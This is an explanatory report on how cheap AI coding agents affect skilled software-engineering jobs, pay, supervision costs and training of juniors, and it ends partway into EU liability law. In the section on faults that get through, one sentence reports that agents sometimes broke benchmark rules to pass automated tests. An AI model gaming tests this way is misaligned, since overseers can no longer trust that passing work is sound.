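# Whether skilled software-engineering jobs will last alongside cheap AI agents: pay, supervision and training

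## What software engineers do and what AI agents now do for them

Software engineering is the work of building computer programs and keeping them useful as their users' needs change. Besides writing code, engineers find out what a customer wants, decide how the program should provide it, check that it does, and repair it when it breaks. Until 2025, people wrote most code. In late 2026, AI coding agents often write it. An agent is a language model that plans and carries out a software task in many steps, running code and other tools, while a person checks some or all of the result. An hour of an agent's work costs a small fraction of an engineer's hour, which raises the question of whether skilled engineering jobs will last and what they will pay.

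Whether skilled software-engineering jobs will last depends largely on which parts of the job agents do. The easiest way to see which parts those are is to follow a single change to a program that people already use.

### One change, from request to repair

Suppose a clinic's booking program texts patients a reminder the day before an appointment. Patients who are travelling sometimes get the text at three in the morning, and the clinic asks for reminders to arrive at a reasonable hour.

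An engineer first has to find out what the clinic means, such as whose time zone counts and what should happen when a patient books late in the evening for the next morning. The answers become acceptance criteria, the conditions that the change has to meet. The engineer then designs the change, working out where the program will get the patient's time zone and which of its other parts the change will affect. Then someone writes the code and tests it. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) describes the usual steps before a change reaches users in a large company: colleagues review the code, automated tests check that it works with existing systems, a scan looks for security holes, and someone approves the release. Afterwards the engineers watch for faults and repair them.

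Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt asked developers in August and September 2026 who should do each of 19 such tasks (*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, 2026). The table gives the answers of the 171 respondents who used agents at least monthly.

| Step | Task | Wholly or mainly a person (%) | Both equally (%) | Wholly or mainly the agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what is wanted | Deciding what the change must achieve | 83 | 9 | 8 |
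| Design | Developing and criticising ideas in a plan | 54 | 31 | 15 |
| Writing code and testing | Writing the change and checking it with tests | 15 | 19 | 66 |
| Testing | Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73 | 16 | 11 |
| Review | Looking for gaps, risks and problems | 36 | 28 | 36 |
| Release | Judging that the change is ready to ship | 86 | 8 | 6 |
| Repair and upkeep | Carrying out routine fixes and clean-up | 8 | 14 | 78 |
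| Repair and upkeep | Deciding when and why to clean up | 74 | 17 | 9 |

So for the clinic, an agent would usually write the new code and run the tests, while a person would decide what counts as a reasonable hour and whether to release the change. Design is shared, with the engineer choosing among options the agent has prepared. Most respondents wanted a person to lead on the plan, but 70% gave the agent the job of tracing how the existing code works, and 84% gave it the job of building throwaway prototypes.

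It isn't settled who reviews an agent's code, but the main reviewer is often the person who set the task. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 agent users in the same two months for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 63% compared an agent's code with the requirements and 56% read through the changed lines, but only 21% relied on another developer for review and 12% on another AI tool. According to *SDAD* (2026), a paper that sets out a development process built around agents, agents help with repair by sorting fault reports, summarising logs and proposing patches, while people remain responsible for keeping the live system running. Ververs and colleagues found almost no dissent from the view that developers should answer for an agent's mistakes.

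Their survey recorded opinions about who *should* do the work, mostly from people working in Germany, but records of actual use show a similar division. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's own agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done. The agent made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Anthropic sells the tool and a language model classified the data.

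Developers also vary a lot around the average. When Wu and colleagues asked how much independence developers gave their agents, differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation and differences between activities only 2%. How much developers delegate also depends on the stakes. Participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) who worked on live enterprise software usually handed over only small tasks that an agent finishes in a minute or less.

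This division of work is changing. Ververs and colleagues compared agent users' 2026 answers with what four well-known early adopters wrote about their methods in 2025. Those four decided for themselves which information mattered for a task and how to split work into pieces small enough for a person to review. A year later, agent users on average regarded both as work shared with the agent.

### From coding assistants to agents

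Coding assistants, which came before agents, suggest code or answer questions while a person writes the program. The version of GitHub Copilot that Raymond and Dillon studied between 2023 and mid-2025 worked inside the engineer's editor. It proposed the rest of a line, a whole function or a test, and the engineer could ask questions about the code in a chat window. The engineer accepted, changed or rejected each proposal before going on. An agent needs much less continuous input. According to *Waypoint* (2026), it can inspect all of a program's code, use tools and change several files.

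An AI agent works in a loop. The engineer writes an instruction, and the model's reply can end in a tool call, which is a request to read a file, edit it or run a command. The software around the model carries out the request and returns the result, and the model replies again. The loop continues until the task looks finished or the agent needs an answer from the engineer. In Anthropic's data, each instruction set off about ten actions on average, and a typical session had about four rounds of instruction and work.

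*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) divides engineers' new work with agents into planning the task, waiting, reviewing, teaching (correcting or redirecting the agent once it has started) and fixing some things by hand. In this report, supervision means specifying a task for an agent, answering its questions, checking its work and taking responsibility for the result.

Agents spread very quickly. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) tracked their use on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. It counted tokens, the units of text (about three quarters of an English word each) in which providers measure and bill use, and classed a token as agentic if it belonged to a response ending in a tool call. The agentic share of tokens rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 21.5% in December, 50.6% in March 2026 and 76.8%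 in September 2026. Monthly agentic use grew about two hundredfold over the year, from 1.8 trillion tokens to 371 trillion, while all other use grew a little less than sixfold.

These numbers exaggerate how many people changed how they work, because agents process so much text. In a sample from the second half of 2026, a coding request on OpenRouter used about 61,000 tokens on average, against about 9,500 for a request that involved neither coding nor agent work. Coding made up only a third of the sampled tokens, and OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's total. Counts of people and projects are less distorted, and they still show rapid adoption. Wu and colleagues cite the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which found that 31% of developers used agents in 2025. They also cite a smaller follow-up from April 2026, which found 59%. *Who Finishes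 the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of projects on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, had adopted agents by February 2026. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) repeats OpenAI's own figure of more than 5 million weekly users for its agent, Codex, by June.

### What juniors learned from routine work

Engineers differ in how much of this work they can take on. A junior engineer, in roughly the first three to five years of work, still needs regular help and review. An experienced engineer can design, judge and take responsibility for software without close help. Both may know the programming language equally well. Much of the difference between them is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down. Codified knowledge is written in texts such as manuals, textbooks and the rules of a language. Examples of tacit knowledge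 in *From Junior to Senior* (2026) include the reasons behind a program's design and a sense of where to look when something breaks. At the clinic, the experienced engineers might all know, though no document mentions it, that the billing system reads the list of reminders at midnight, so a reminder moved past midnight produces a second bill.

Language models learn largely from text, and the knowledge they supply most easily is codified. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of how AI changes the returns to schooling and experience, builds an economic model on this idea. The model makes the strong assumption that codified knowledge from a machine replaces a worker's own codified knowledge one for one. Experience, by contrast, gives people in the model repeated chances to build tacit knowledge through practice and feedback.

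Some agent failures fit this distinction. *PRAXIS* (2026), which deals with agents in specialised codebases, describes an agent that submitted well-formed code that failed every test. The agent had no information about an unwritten convention between parts of the program, and nothing in the files it could see hinted at one. An engineer interviewed for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) similarly complained that explaining how the team's code worked could take longer than doing the task. But *PRAXIS* also notes that tacit knowledge can surface during development, and once somebody has written it down, an agent can use it.

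Software engineers used to build tacit knowledge as juniors, by doing routine work such as small features, simple repairs and tests. They were slow and their code needed checking, but they cost less than experienced staff and somebody had to do the work. They got practice on real programs and comments from people who knew those programs well. Raymond and Dillon found that before Copilot's launch 72% of junior technical hires went into roles heavy in coding. This is the work that agents now do most readily. Juniors may also be learning less from their colleagues. In Anthropic's 2025 interviews, some staff reported that junior colleagues came to them with questions less often because they asked Claude first. Those interviews covered only one AI company, whose staff were using the models of August 2025.

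### Three forces on the number of jobs

A piece of software that takes less labour does not have to mean fewer engineers. The number of jobs can be written as

jobs = L × Q + N

where L is the labour in each piece of software, in engineer-years, Q is the number of pieces that buyers order in a year, and N is the number of jobs in tasks that did not exist before. Take a market that orders 1,000 pieces a year, each needing a tenth of an engineer-year. It employs 100 engineers. If agents halve the labour per piece and nothing else changes, 50 jobs remain. If lower prices lead buyers to order 1,600 pieces, there are 80, and 10 jobs in new tasks bring the total to 90. Without any new tasks, orders would have to double to keep all 100. How far orders rise when the price falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price drops by one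 per cent.

There is some evidence for each force, most of it from companies that adopted agents early. On labour per piece, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company was producing more code per person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports from the same study that engineers' commits (saved changes to the code) rose fivefold in six months. The amount of useful software probably rose by a different factor, since commits vary in size and value.

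The staff Anthropic surveyed in August 2025 estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done, including dashboards, small internal tools and exploratory projects. This shows that engineers build more when building takes less effort, but not how much more software outside customers would pay for.

Researchers have studied automation in safety-critical systems since the early 1980s. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, draws on their field to argue that automation gives people different work, some of it new, rather than simply less. Wilmers and colleagues describe one new task, "meta-work", in which employees build tools to monitor their agents and keep track of the agents' output. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. But a new task may not stay with people for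 long. Splitting work into reviewable pieces for an agent was fairly new in 2025, and agents already do some of it.

The total can also hide a change in who has the jobs. Raymond and Dillon point out that a firm may shift tasks between junior and experienced staff, as well as produce more or need less labour. Borri and colleagues find that companies more exposed to agents later advertised fewer jobs, with the drop mainly below senior level.

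The argument that skilled jobs will last is that cheap agents lead buyers to order much more software, and every order still needs someone to work out what the customer wants, judge the result and take responsibility for it. That judgement depends on tacit knowledge, which people build slowly, so experienced engineers become scarce relative to the work and can earn good pay.

The argument that skilled software-engineering jobs will not last is that agents keep taking over steps that engineers did themselves until recently, so the labour needed for each piece of software may fall faster than demand for software grows. Even if a person must always approve the work, one engineer may come to approve the work of many agents, and competition for the few remaining jobs would push pay down.

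## Comparing the cost of a supervised agent with that of an experienced engineer

The cost of a supervised agent includes its tokens and the time an engineer spends supervising it and redoing work that fails. A fair comparison also has to account for faults that aren't caught in review.

### The formula and an example

For a single task,

cost of the agent route = tokens + supervision hours × wage + chance of rejection × cost of redoing the work + extra chance of an undetected fault × the loss it causes

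The wage here is the engineer's full hourly cost to the employer. The chance of a fault is "extra" because engineers also let faults through, so only the difference between the two routes counts.

In this illustrative example, an experienced engineer would take 8 hours to do a task at $120 an hour, for a total of $960. If an agent does the task, the engineer spends 1.5 hours supervising it, and one result in five is so poor that the engineer redoes the whole task by hand.

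| Part of the cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | | $40 |
| Supervision | 1.5 hours × $120 | $180 |
| Redoing rejected work | 20% × $960 | $192 |
| Total before undetected faults | | $412 |

Using the agent saves $548 per task, excluding the cost of undetected faults. Dividing $548 by the loss from one fault gives the extra risk of a fault that would cancel the saving. If a fault costs $10,000, that risk is 5.5 percentage points, or about one more fault in every 18 tasks. If it costs $1 million, the risk is 0.055 points, or one more in about 1,800. The same agent could therefore be worth using for an internal dashboard but not for a payment system.

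The result is less sensitive to the other numbers. Leaving faults aside, the agent route stays cheaper until supervision takes just over 6 hours, or until the engineer has to redo 77% of the results. An attempt costs $220 in tokens and supervision, so it is worth making if it has more than a 23% chance of saving $960 of work. But this assumes the supervisor can tell a good result from a bad one in an hour and a half.

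*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) presents a more general model of the comparison, in which an organisation gives each task to the person or agent with the lowest cost after adjusting for risk. A person may therefore get the task even when an agent's direct cost is lower. The model also spreads the fixed cost of an AI system over the number of times the organisation uses it. If a company spends $50,000 on preparing its tests and instructions for agents, that adds $50 to each task when it has 1,000 tasks, but only $5 when it has 10,000. The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often agents would have the lower risk-adjusted cost, but it shows why a company might sensibly use agents for some tasks and engineers for others.

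### What the tokens cost

Providers charge separately for input, which the model reads, and output, which it writes. They charge much less for recently processed input that they have stored in a cache. The table uses list prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Amplifying's *Coding Models Index*, from the autumn of 2026. The last column shows the cost of an illustrative task with 2 million tokens of new input, 20 million of cached input and half a million of output, excluding any extra charge for storing text in the cache.

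| Model | New input ($ per million tokens) | Reused input | Output | Illustrative task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 | $44 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | $22 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | $11 |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 1.40 | 0.26 | 4.40 | $10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak rate | 0.30 | 0.006 | 1.20 | $1.30 |

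Models use different numbers of tokens on the same task, and a cheap model that fails more often costs more in supervision and rework. Switching from Fable 5.2 to DeepSeek in the example would save about $39 in tokens, but four more rejections per hundred tasks would cancel that saving.

A task that costs $40 in tokens is a large one. A typical session in Anthropic's usage data has about 40 actions and could use up to 2.4 million tokens, assuming coding requests of the average size in the data from Borri and colleagues. If 90% of those tokens were reused input and 1% were output, the session would cost about $3 on Fable 5.2. This estimate is rough because the two datasets cover different users.

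Reported spending is consistent with small bills for most engineers and very large ones for a few. Anthropic says that large organisations spend an average of about $13 per developer on Claude Code for each day of use, or $150 to $250 a month, and that 90% of users stay below $30 a day. In the example, $13 buys six or seven minutes of the engineer's time. At Uber, monthly costs per engineer ranged from $150 to $2,000, according to Silicon Canals. Uber's chief technology officer said the company had used up its AI budget for the whole year within a few months (Bratton, 2026, *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*). Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each agent tool, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (Willison, 2026).

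Spending is far higher at the companies that build AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That would pay for five hours of the engineer's time in the example. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, or over seven days of the engineer's time. But OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and its researchers run experiments as well as build software. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) repeats an Axios quote from an Nvidia vice president, who described the team's computing costs as "far beyond the costs of the employees". That team works on deep learning, though, and may need the computers for much more than coding agents.

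Gartner, a market research firm, predicts that AI coding costs will pass the average developer's salary by 2028 (Hale, 2026, *'Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone'*). According to Silicon Canals, the forecast uses a global average salary of about $2,000 a month. The engineer in the example costs that much in about two days, so even if Gartner is right, tokens could remain a small part of the cost where engineers are expensive.

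### Why the bill can rise while prices fall

A company's bill is the price per token times the number of tokens per task times the number of tasks. If the price per token halves but each task needs three times as many tokens, each task costs 1.5 times as much.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of about five to ten each year. ITPro cites an index of what buyers paid, which fell from over $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents in early September. But spending per developer has risen. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gave an average of $6 per developer per day for Claude Code in mid-2025, and the current figure is $13. The median at OpenAI rose from about $50 a day in April 2026 to $150 in June and $600 in late August, according to Willison's (2026) reading of the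 company's chart. Emberson fits a similar trend to the data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

One reason is that users move to more capable models. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on tests of AI ability came from more expensive models. Users who adopt the newest model for harder work can therefore spend more, even as models that match last year's performance get cheaper.

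Agents also reread the same text repeatedly. Claude Code sends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on. That makes 110,000 tokens over 10 steps but 1.64 million, about 15 times as many, over 40. Caching makes this affordable, since reused input on Fable 5.2 costs a fortieth as much as new input. But for companies that pay by the token, the cache normally lapses after five minutes, so a supervisor who takes ten minutes to answer a question can make the agent process the whole conversation again as new input.

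Anthropic estimates that a team of agents uses about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session when the agents plan their work before starting, because each agent keeps its own copy of the context. A single agent uses 10 to 50 times as many tokens on a task as a simple chat prompt, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

A model can also cost less per task than its token price suggests. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 at 2.5 times the token price of its predecessor, and at the same list price as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on its coding index, but that Astra cost about 60% as much per task because it used fewer tokens.

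A larger AI bill may mean that engineers are getting more done, but companies find this hard to prove. Uber had ranked its teams internally by how much they used AI tools, to encourage use. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the spending becomes harder to justify if the company can't connect it to useful features for customers (Fortune, 2026).

### How much of an engineer's time agents save

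Supervision hours matter more than tokens in most cost calculations, and they are harder to measure. The best evidence comes from trials in which researchers randomly decide whether a developer may use AI on a task, then compare completion times.

Early trials mostly used coding assistants and short, well-defined tasks. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of 67 sources, cites a GitHub experiment in which developers finished about 55% faster and a Google trial that found a 21% gain. Between February and June 2025, the research organisation METR tested harder conditions, with 16 experienced developers working on 246 real tasks they chose from open-source projects they knew well. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards, they still believed AI had sped them up.

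That result is out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

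METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and other developers refused to take part. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) may also have put people off. METR had trouble measuring time as well, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a gain of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. This difference supports the idea that the held-back tasks would have raised the estimate.

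In the illustrative example, the engineer spends 1.5 hours supervising the agent and an average of 1.6 hours redoing rejected work, for a total of 3.1 hours instead of 8. This 61% reduction is much larger than METR measured. The table applies METR's percentages to the same 8-hour task and adds $40 for tokens in each case.

| Source of the time estimate | Engineer's hours | Labour and tokens | Saving on $960 |
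|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | 9.5 | $1,182 | −$222 |
| METR, late 2025, new recruits | 7.7 | $962 | −$2 |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | 6.6 | $827 | $133 |
| Illustrative example | 3.1 | $412 | $548 |

If a fault cost $10,000 and the engineer saved only 18% of the time, an extra fault risk of 1.3% would cancel the gain, compared with 5.5% in the example. But Anthropic and OpenAI have released several much stronger models since METR published its second set of results in February 2026. The trials also averaged over whatever the developers chose to do with AI, while a manager can give agents only the tasks that suit them. In late 2026, agents could plausibly save more than half of the engineer's time on well-chosen tasks, though METR's trials don't demonstrate this.

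OpenAI used an AI system to classify six months of its researchers' sessions and found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. The example's task is at the top of that range, so its 1.5 hours of supervision have to cover interventions during the work as well as the final check.

### How often people reject or redo the work

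Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, give some idea of rejection rates. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's version is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, released in November. Many of the projects involve architecture, video or 3D design, so the score is only a rough guide to how well agents do software work.

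FrontierCode 2.0 is closer to an engineer's work. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* describes a version in which an attempt scores zero if it has any fault serious enough to block the change, and between 70% and 100% otherwise. Anthropic reports an average of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier. If Anthropic used the same scale, between 49% and 70% of attempts had no blocking faults, and a careful supervisor would have rejected the other 30% to 51%.

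With those rejection rates, the agent route in the example would cost between about $510 and $710, still well below $960. Benchmark designers choose difficult tasks, so the rejection rate on everyday work should be lower. Redoing work should often cost less too, because an engineer can repair part of a bad result or let the agent try again. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance of rejection, repeating the $220 attempt until one succeeded would cost $275 on average. But failures tend to repeat, because an agent that lacks some fact about the program will still lack it on the second try.

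A company's decision to accept an agent's work is also less reliable than a benchmark score, because the supervisor has no known correct answer to check the work against. Some work passes review but needs changing soon afterwards. Farrag cites an analysis of 153 million changed lines by GitClear, a company that measures code, which projected that the share of lines reverted or updated within two weeks would double by 2024. The analysis covers the period of coding assistants rather than agents, and doesn't measure how much of the rewriting was due to AI.

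### Faults that get through

The evidence on undetected faults is mixed and mostly old. Farrag cites Google's 2024 DORA report, from a long-running study of how companies deliver software, which associated a 25% rise in AI adoption with a 7.2% fall in the stability of releases. Dubach, in an article updated in October 2026, cites later DORA work that links AI adoption to faster delivery but also to greater instability. Farrag also describes a randomised study of 202 developers in which AI improved the reliability of code by about 3%, though GitHub ran the study and sells the tool it tested. For some tasks, the risk of undetected faults could even be lower with agents, if they write more thorough tests than a busy engineer would.

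When a fault could cause a large loss, a buyer can't tell from experience whether a supervised agent costs less than an engineer. If a team completes a number of tasks without a serious fault, the upper limit on its true fault rate is about three divided by that number, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5.5% therefore takes about 55 clean tasks, which a team might finish in a few weeks, but ruling out a rate above 0.055% takes about 5,500. Few buyers can measure the fault rate precisely enough to decide when the possible loss is $1 million, so whoever would bear that loss has reason to be cautious.

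The buyer can pay for more checking. Another hour of the engineer's time costs $120, so it is worth adding if it cuts the chance of a $10,000 fault by at least 1.2 percentage points. For a $1 million fault, a cut of 0.012 percentage points is enough. The right amount of supervision therefore rises with the possible loss, as long as the supervisor has attention to spare. Automated tests help, but passing them doesn't prove that the work is sound. Artificial Analysis gives a score of zero to some attempts that would have passed its tests, because the agent broke the rules to pass them.

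### Common mistakes in the calculation

Managers who count lines of code may overestimate how much an agent saves. Suppose the engineer would have made the change in 100 lines for $960, or $9.60 a line, while the agent takes 400 lines and costs $412, or about $1.03 a line. The agent's cost per line is about a ninth of the engineer's, but its cost for the task is a little under half. Anthropic's Claude Code dashboard counts the lines users accept and doesn't subtract lines they delete later, so a team appears productive even if it discards the code the same day.

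Leaving out review time makes an even bigger difference. If only tokens are counted, the task in the example costs $40 and the agent looks 24 times cheaper than the engineer. The review can also fall to someone other than the developer using the agent. Farrag cites records covering more than 10,000 developers in which a 98% rise in merged pull requests (changes that pass review and join the shared code) came with a 91% rise in review time. The organisations' overall delivery didn't improve. A manager who had asked only the developers using AI would have missed the extra time their reviewers spent.

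An MIT Technology Review article, as summarised by Newsroom America, recommends dividing the total cost of AI-assisted development by the number of merged pull requests, while also tracking defects and rework. Cost per merged pull request is a better measure than cost per token, as long as the total includes the time everyone spends supervising and reviewing. But engineers can lower it by splitting one change into three pull requests, so it works best for comparing similar changes.

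Maintenance is easy to ignore because it is done later and often paid for from a different budget. The $548 saved in the example pays for about four and a half hours of an engineer's time. If the agent's code is harder to understand and takes an extra hour a year to maintain, the saving will be gone before the end of the fifth year. Agents can do much of the maintenance too, and better ones may clean up what earlier ones wrote, so the extra cost could be smaller than it now appears. But each repair would be another supervised task that uses tokens, needs checking and could introduce a fault.

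## When buyers pay more for experienced people

The experience premium is the extra pay or price that experienced engineers command over junior ones, or over agent work. The buyer may be an employer, a company that outsources its software or a client who hires a freelancer. In each case, there is a limit to what the premium is worth:

largest premium worth paying = cut in the chance of a serious fault × loss from the fault + saving on failed attempts

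Suppose a shop wants a new payment feature, and a serious fault in it would cost the shop $100,000. The chance of such a fault is 5% with a careless seller and 1% with a careful one, so the careful seller is worth up to $4,000 more, even if both deliver at the first attempt. If a fault cost only $5,000, the careful seller would be worth at most $200 more. The possible loss matters more than any other number, as in the comparison of an agent with an engineer.

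### Telling careful sellers from careless ones

The shop will pay this premium only if it can tell which sellers are careful. Say the feature is worth $10,000 to the shop or, allowing for faults, $9,000 from a careful seller and $5,000 from a careless one. A careful seller won't do the job for less than $6,000, while a careless one will do it for $3,000. If half the sellers are careful and the shop can't tell which, it will offer up to $7,000, which careful sellers will still accept. If fewer than a quarter are careful, its best offer falls below $6,000 and the careful sellers leave the market.

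Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the market for agent work to become one when sellers bear little of the loss if the work fails. Agents make the problem worse because they let a careless seller deliver code that looks professional.

A long record of sound work helps buyers recognise a careful seller, and experienced people are more likely to have one. A warranty can also help. Promising to cover the loss from any serious fault costs a careful seller $1,000 on average and a careless one $5,000. The careful seller can then offer the feature for $7,000, while the careless one loses money at any price below $8,000. But buyers can rely on the promise only if the seller is able to pay $100,000, which favours large firms over freelancers.

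Malik (2026), in *Indian IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals driven by AI*, describes a shift in outsourcing contracts from billing for time or charging a fixed price to charging for results. Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh (2026), in *AI reshapes India’s IT services sector contracts*, describe a June 2025 cloud-management deal in which the German utility E.ON pays the Indian company HCLTech nothing in the first year, and later payments depend on efficiency gains and business results. At Tata Consultancy Services, about 80% of contracts in the segment that covers finance and human resources now depend on outcomes. A client with such a contract has less need to judge the staff's experience in advance. The seller still has a reason to employ experienced people, but only if they improve the results enough to cover their pay.

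### Why checking could become the scarce skill

Catalini and colleagues offer the most developed argument that experience will keep its value. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In their model, more computing power and knowledge keep lowering the cost of having an agent do a task. The verification cost, which is the time and money needed to find out whether the work is right, depends on people:

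verification cost = expert's wage × time until a mistake shows ÷ expert's experience

A mistake that stops a program from running shows up in seconds, while a poor database design may take years to cause trouble. A long wait makes checking more of a burden, even if the check itself is short, because the checker remains responsible in the meantime. Experience reduces this burden because an expert can often foresee the result.

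A firm can safely give a task to an agent if the agent costs less than a person's wage and the verification cost is below the most the firm will pay for checking (its verification budget). The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. If agents can affordably do 80% of tasks and people can affordably check 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points, and firms will be tempted to leave at least 30% of tasks unchecked. As agents get cheaper, the gap widens and good checkers become the scarce input.

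Buyers won't necessarily pay for experienced people. If doubling an expert's experience raises the wage by half, the verification cost falls by a quarter. If it triples the wage, the cost rises by half, and some buyers will do without expert checking. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire experts where failure is expensive for the firm, as in health care, finance and defence. Where the harm is spread over many people and the firm bears little of it, they expect the budget for checking to collapse.

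The conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model treats measurable and unmeasurable work as complements, so having more of one makes the other more valuable. Its core version takes wages and verification budgets as given, so it can't predict the size of the premium. It also counts any check that can be turned into a measurement, such as an automated test, as work for machines, so only the remaining checks are scarce. Software engineers have already turned a lot of checking into tests, and agents can learn to do more of it from the records of engineers' reviews. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". They argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because both may miss the same faults, but they assume the size of this effect rather than measure it.

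### Knowledge of the subject and knowledge of code

An experienced person may also get more out of the same agent. Anthropic tested this with its roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. It used a language model to rate the user's expertise in each session's task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and which of the two corrected the other. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner, while an accountant who had never programmed but knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce would count as an expert.

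A session counted as a verified success if the user achieved the goal and hard evidence confirmed it, such as passing tests, saved changes that matched the task or the user's confirmation. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, month, subject and estimated value.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
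| Verified success after the session hit trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

A coding background made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The two groups reached at least partial success at almost the same rate, 89% and 88%. Managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers, though this may be because managers more often say so when they get what they wanted.

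If every attempt costs the same, a verified success costs about twice as much with a novice as with someone more expert, so a buyer should be willing to pay a lot to avoid a novice. But an expert is worth at most 18% more per attempt than an intermediate user (a 33% success rate against 28%), and a software background is worth about 17% more (34% against 29%). The case for an expert is stronger when the work goes wrong, since experts then succeed almost four times as often as novices.

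Expert users also get more work from each instruction. A typical instruction from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. After Anthropic adjusted for differences in the task, occupation, month and model, each step up the expertise scale added only 13% to the output, or about 60% over the four steps from novice to expert. Most of the fivefold difference in output therefore probably has causes other than expertise.

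These results may overstate the effect of expertise, because expertise and success were both judged from the same transcript, and a user whose session is going well has fewer chances to look confused. The results may also understate the effect, because Anthropic couldn't see whether the code failed later. The 18% therefore doesn't account for later failures, which the shop paid $4,000 more to avoid. People also chose their own tasks, so a lawyer's script may have been easier than an engineer's payment system even if both had the same estimated value.

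The useful expertise often belongs to the customer, a less welcome finding for engineers. If an accountant can direct the agent, the accountant earns the premium for knowing the accounting rules. An engineer who knows both the business and the software should do better than one who knows only a programming language.

Experienced engineers also have an advantage when requests are vague, because somebody has to decide what the buyer needs before an agent can build it. Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025 for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. One web developer said that clients often build 60% to 70% of a project with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it. The client pays for less work, but the remaining work is harder. This is one developer's account of other people's projects, so it shows how experience could earn a premium, but not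 how often it does.

### What liability law and insurance require

Some buyers want a person or company that must pay if the software causes harm. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet, and treats the software's developer as a manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

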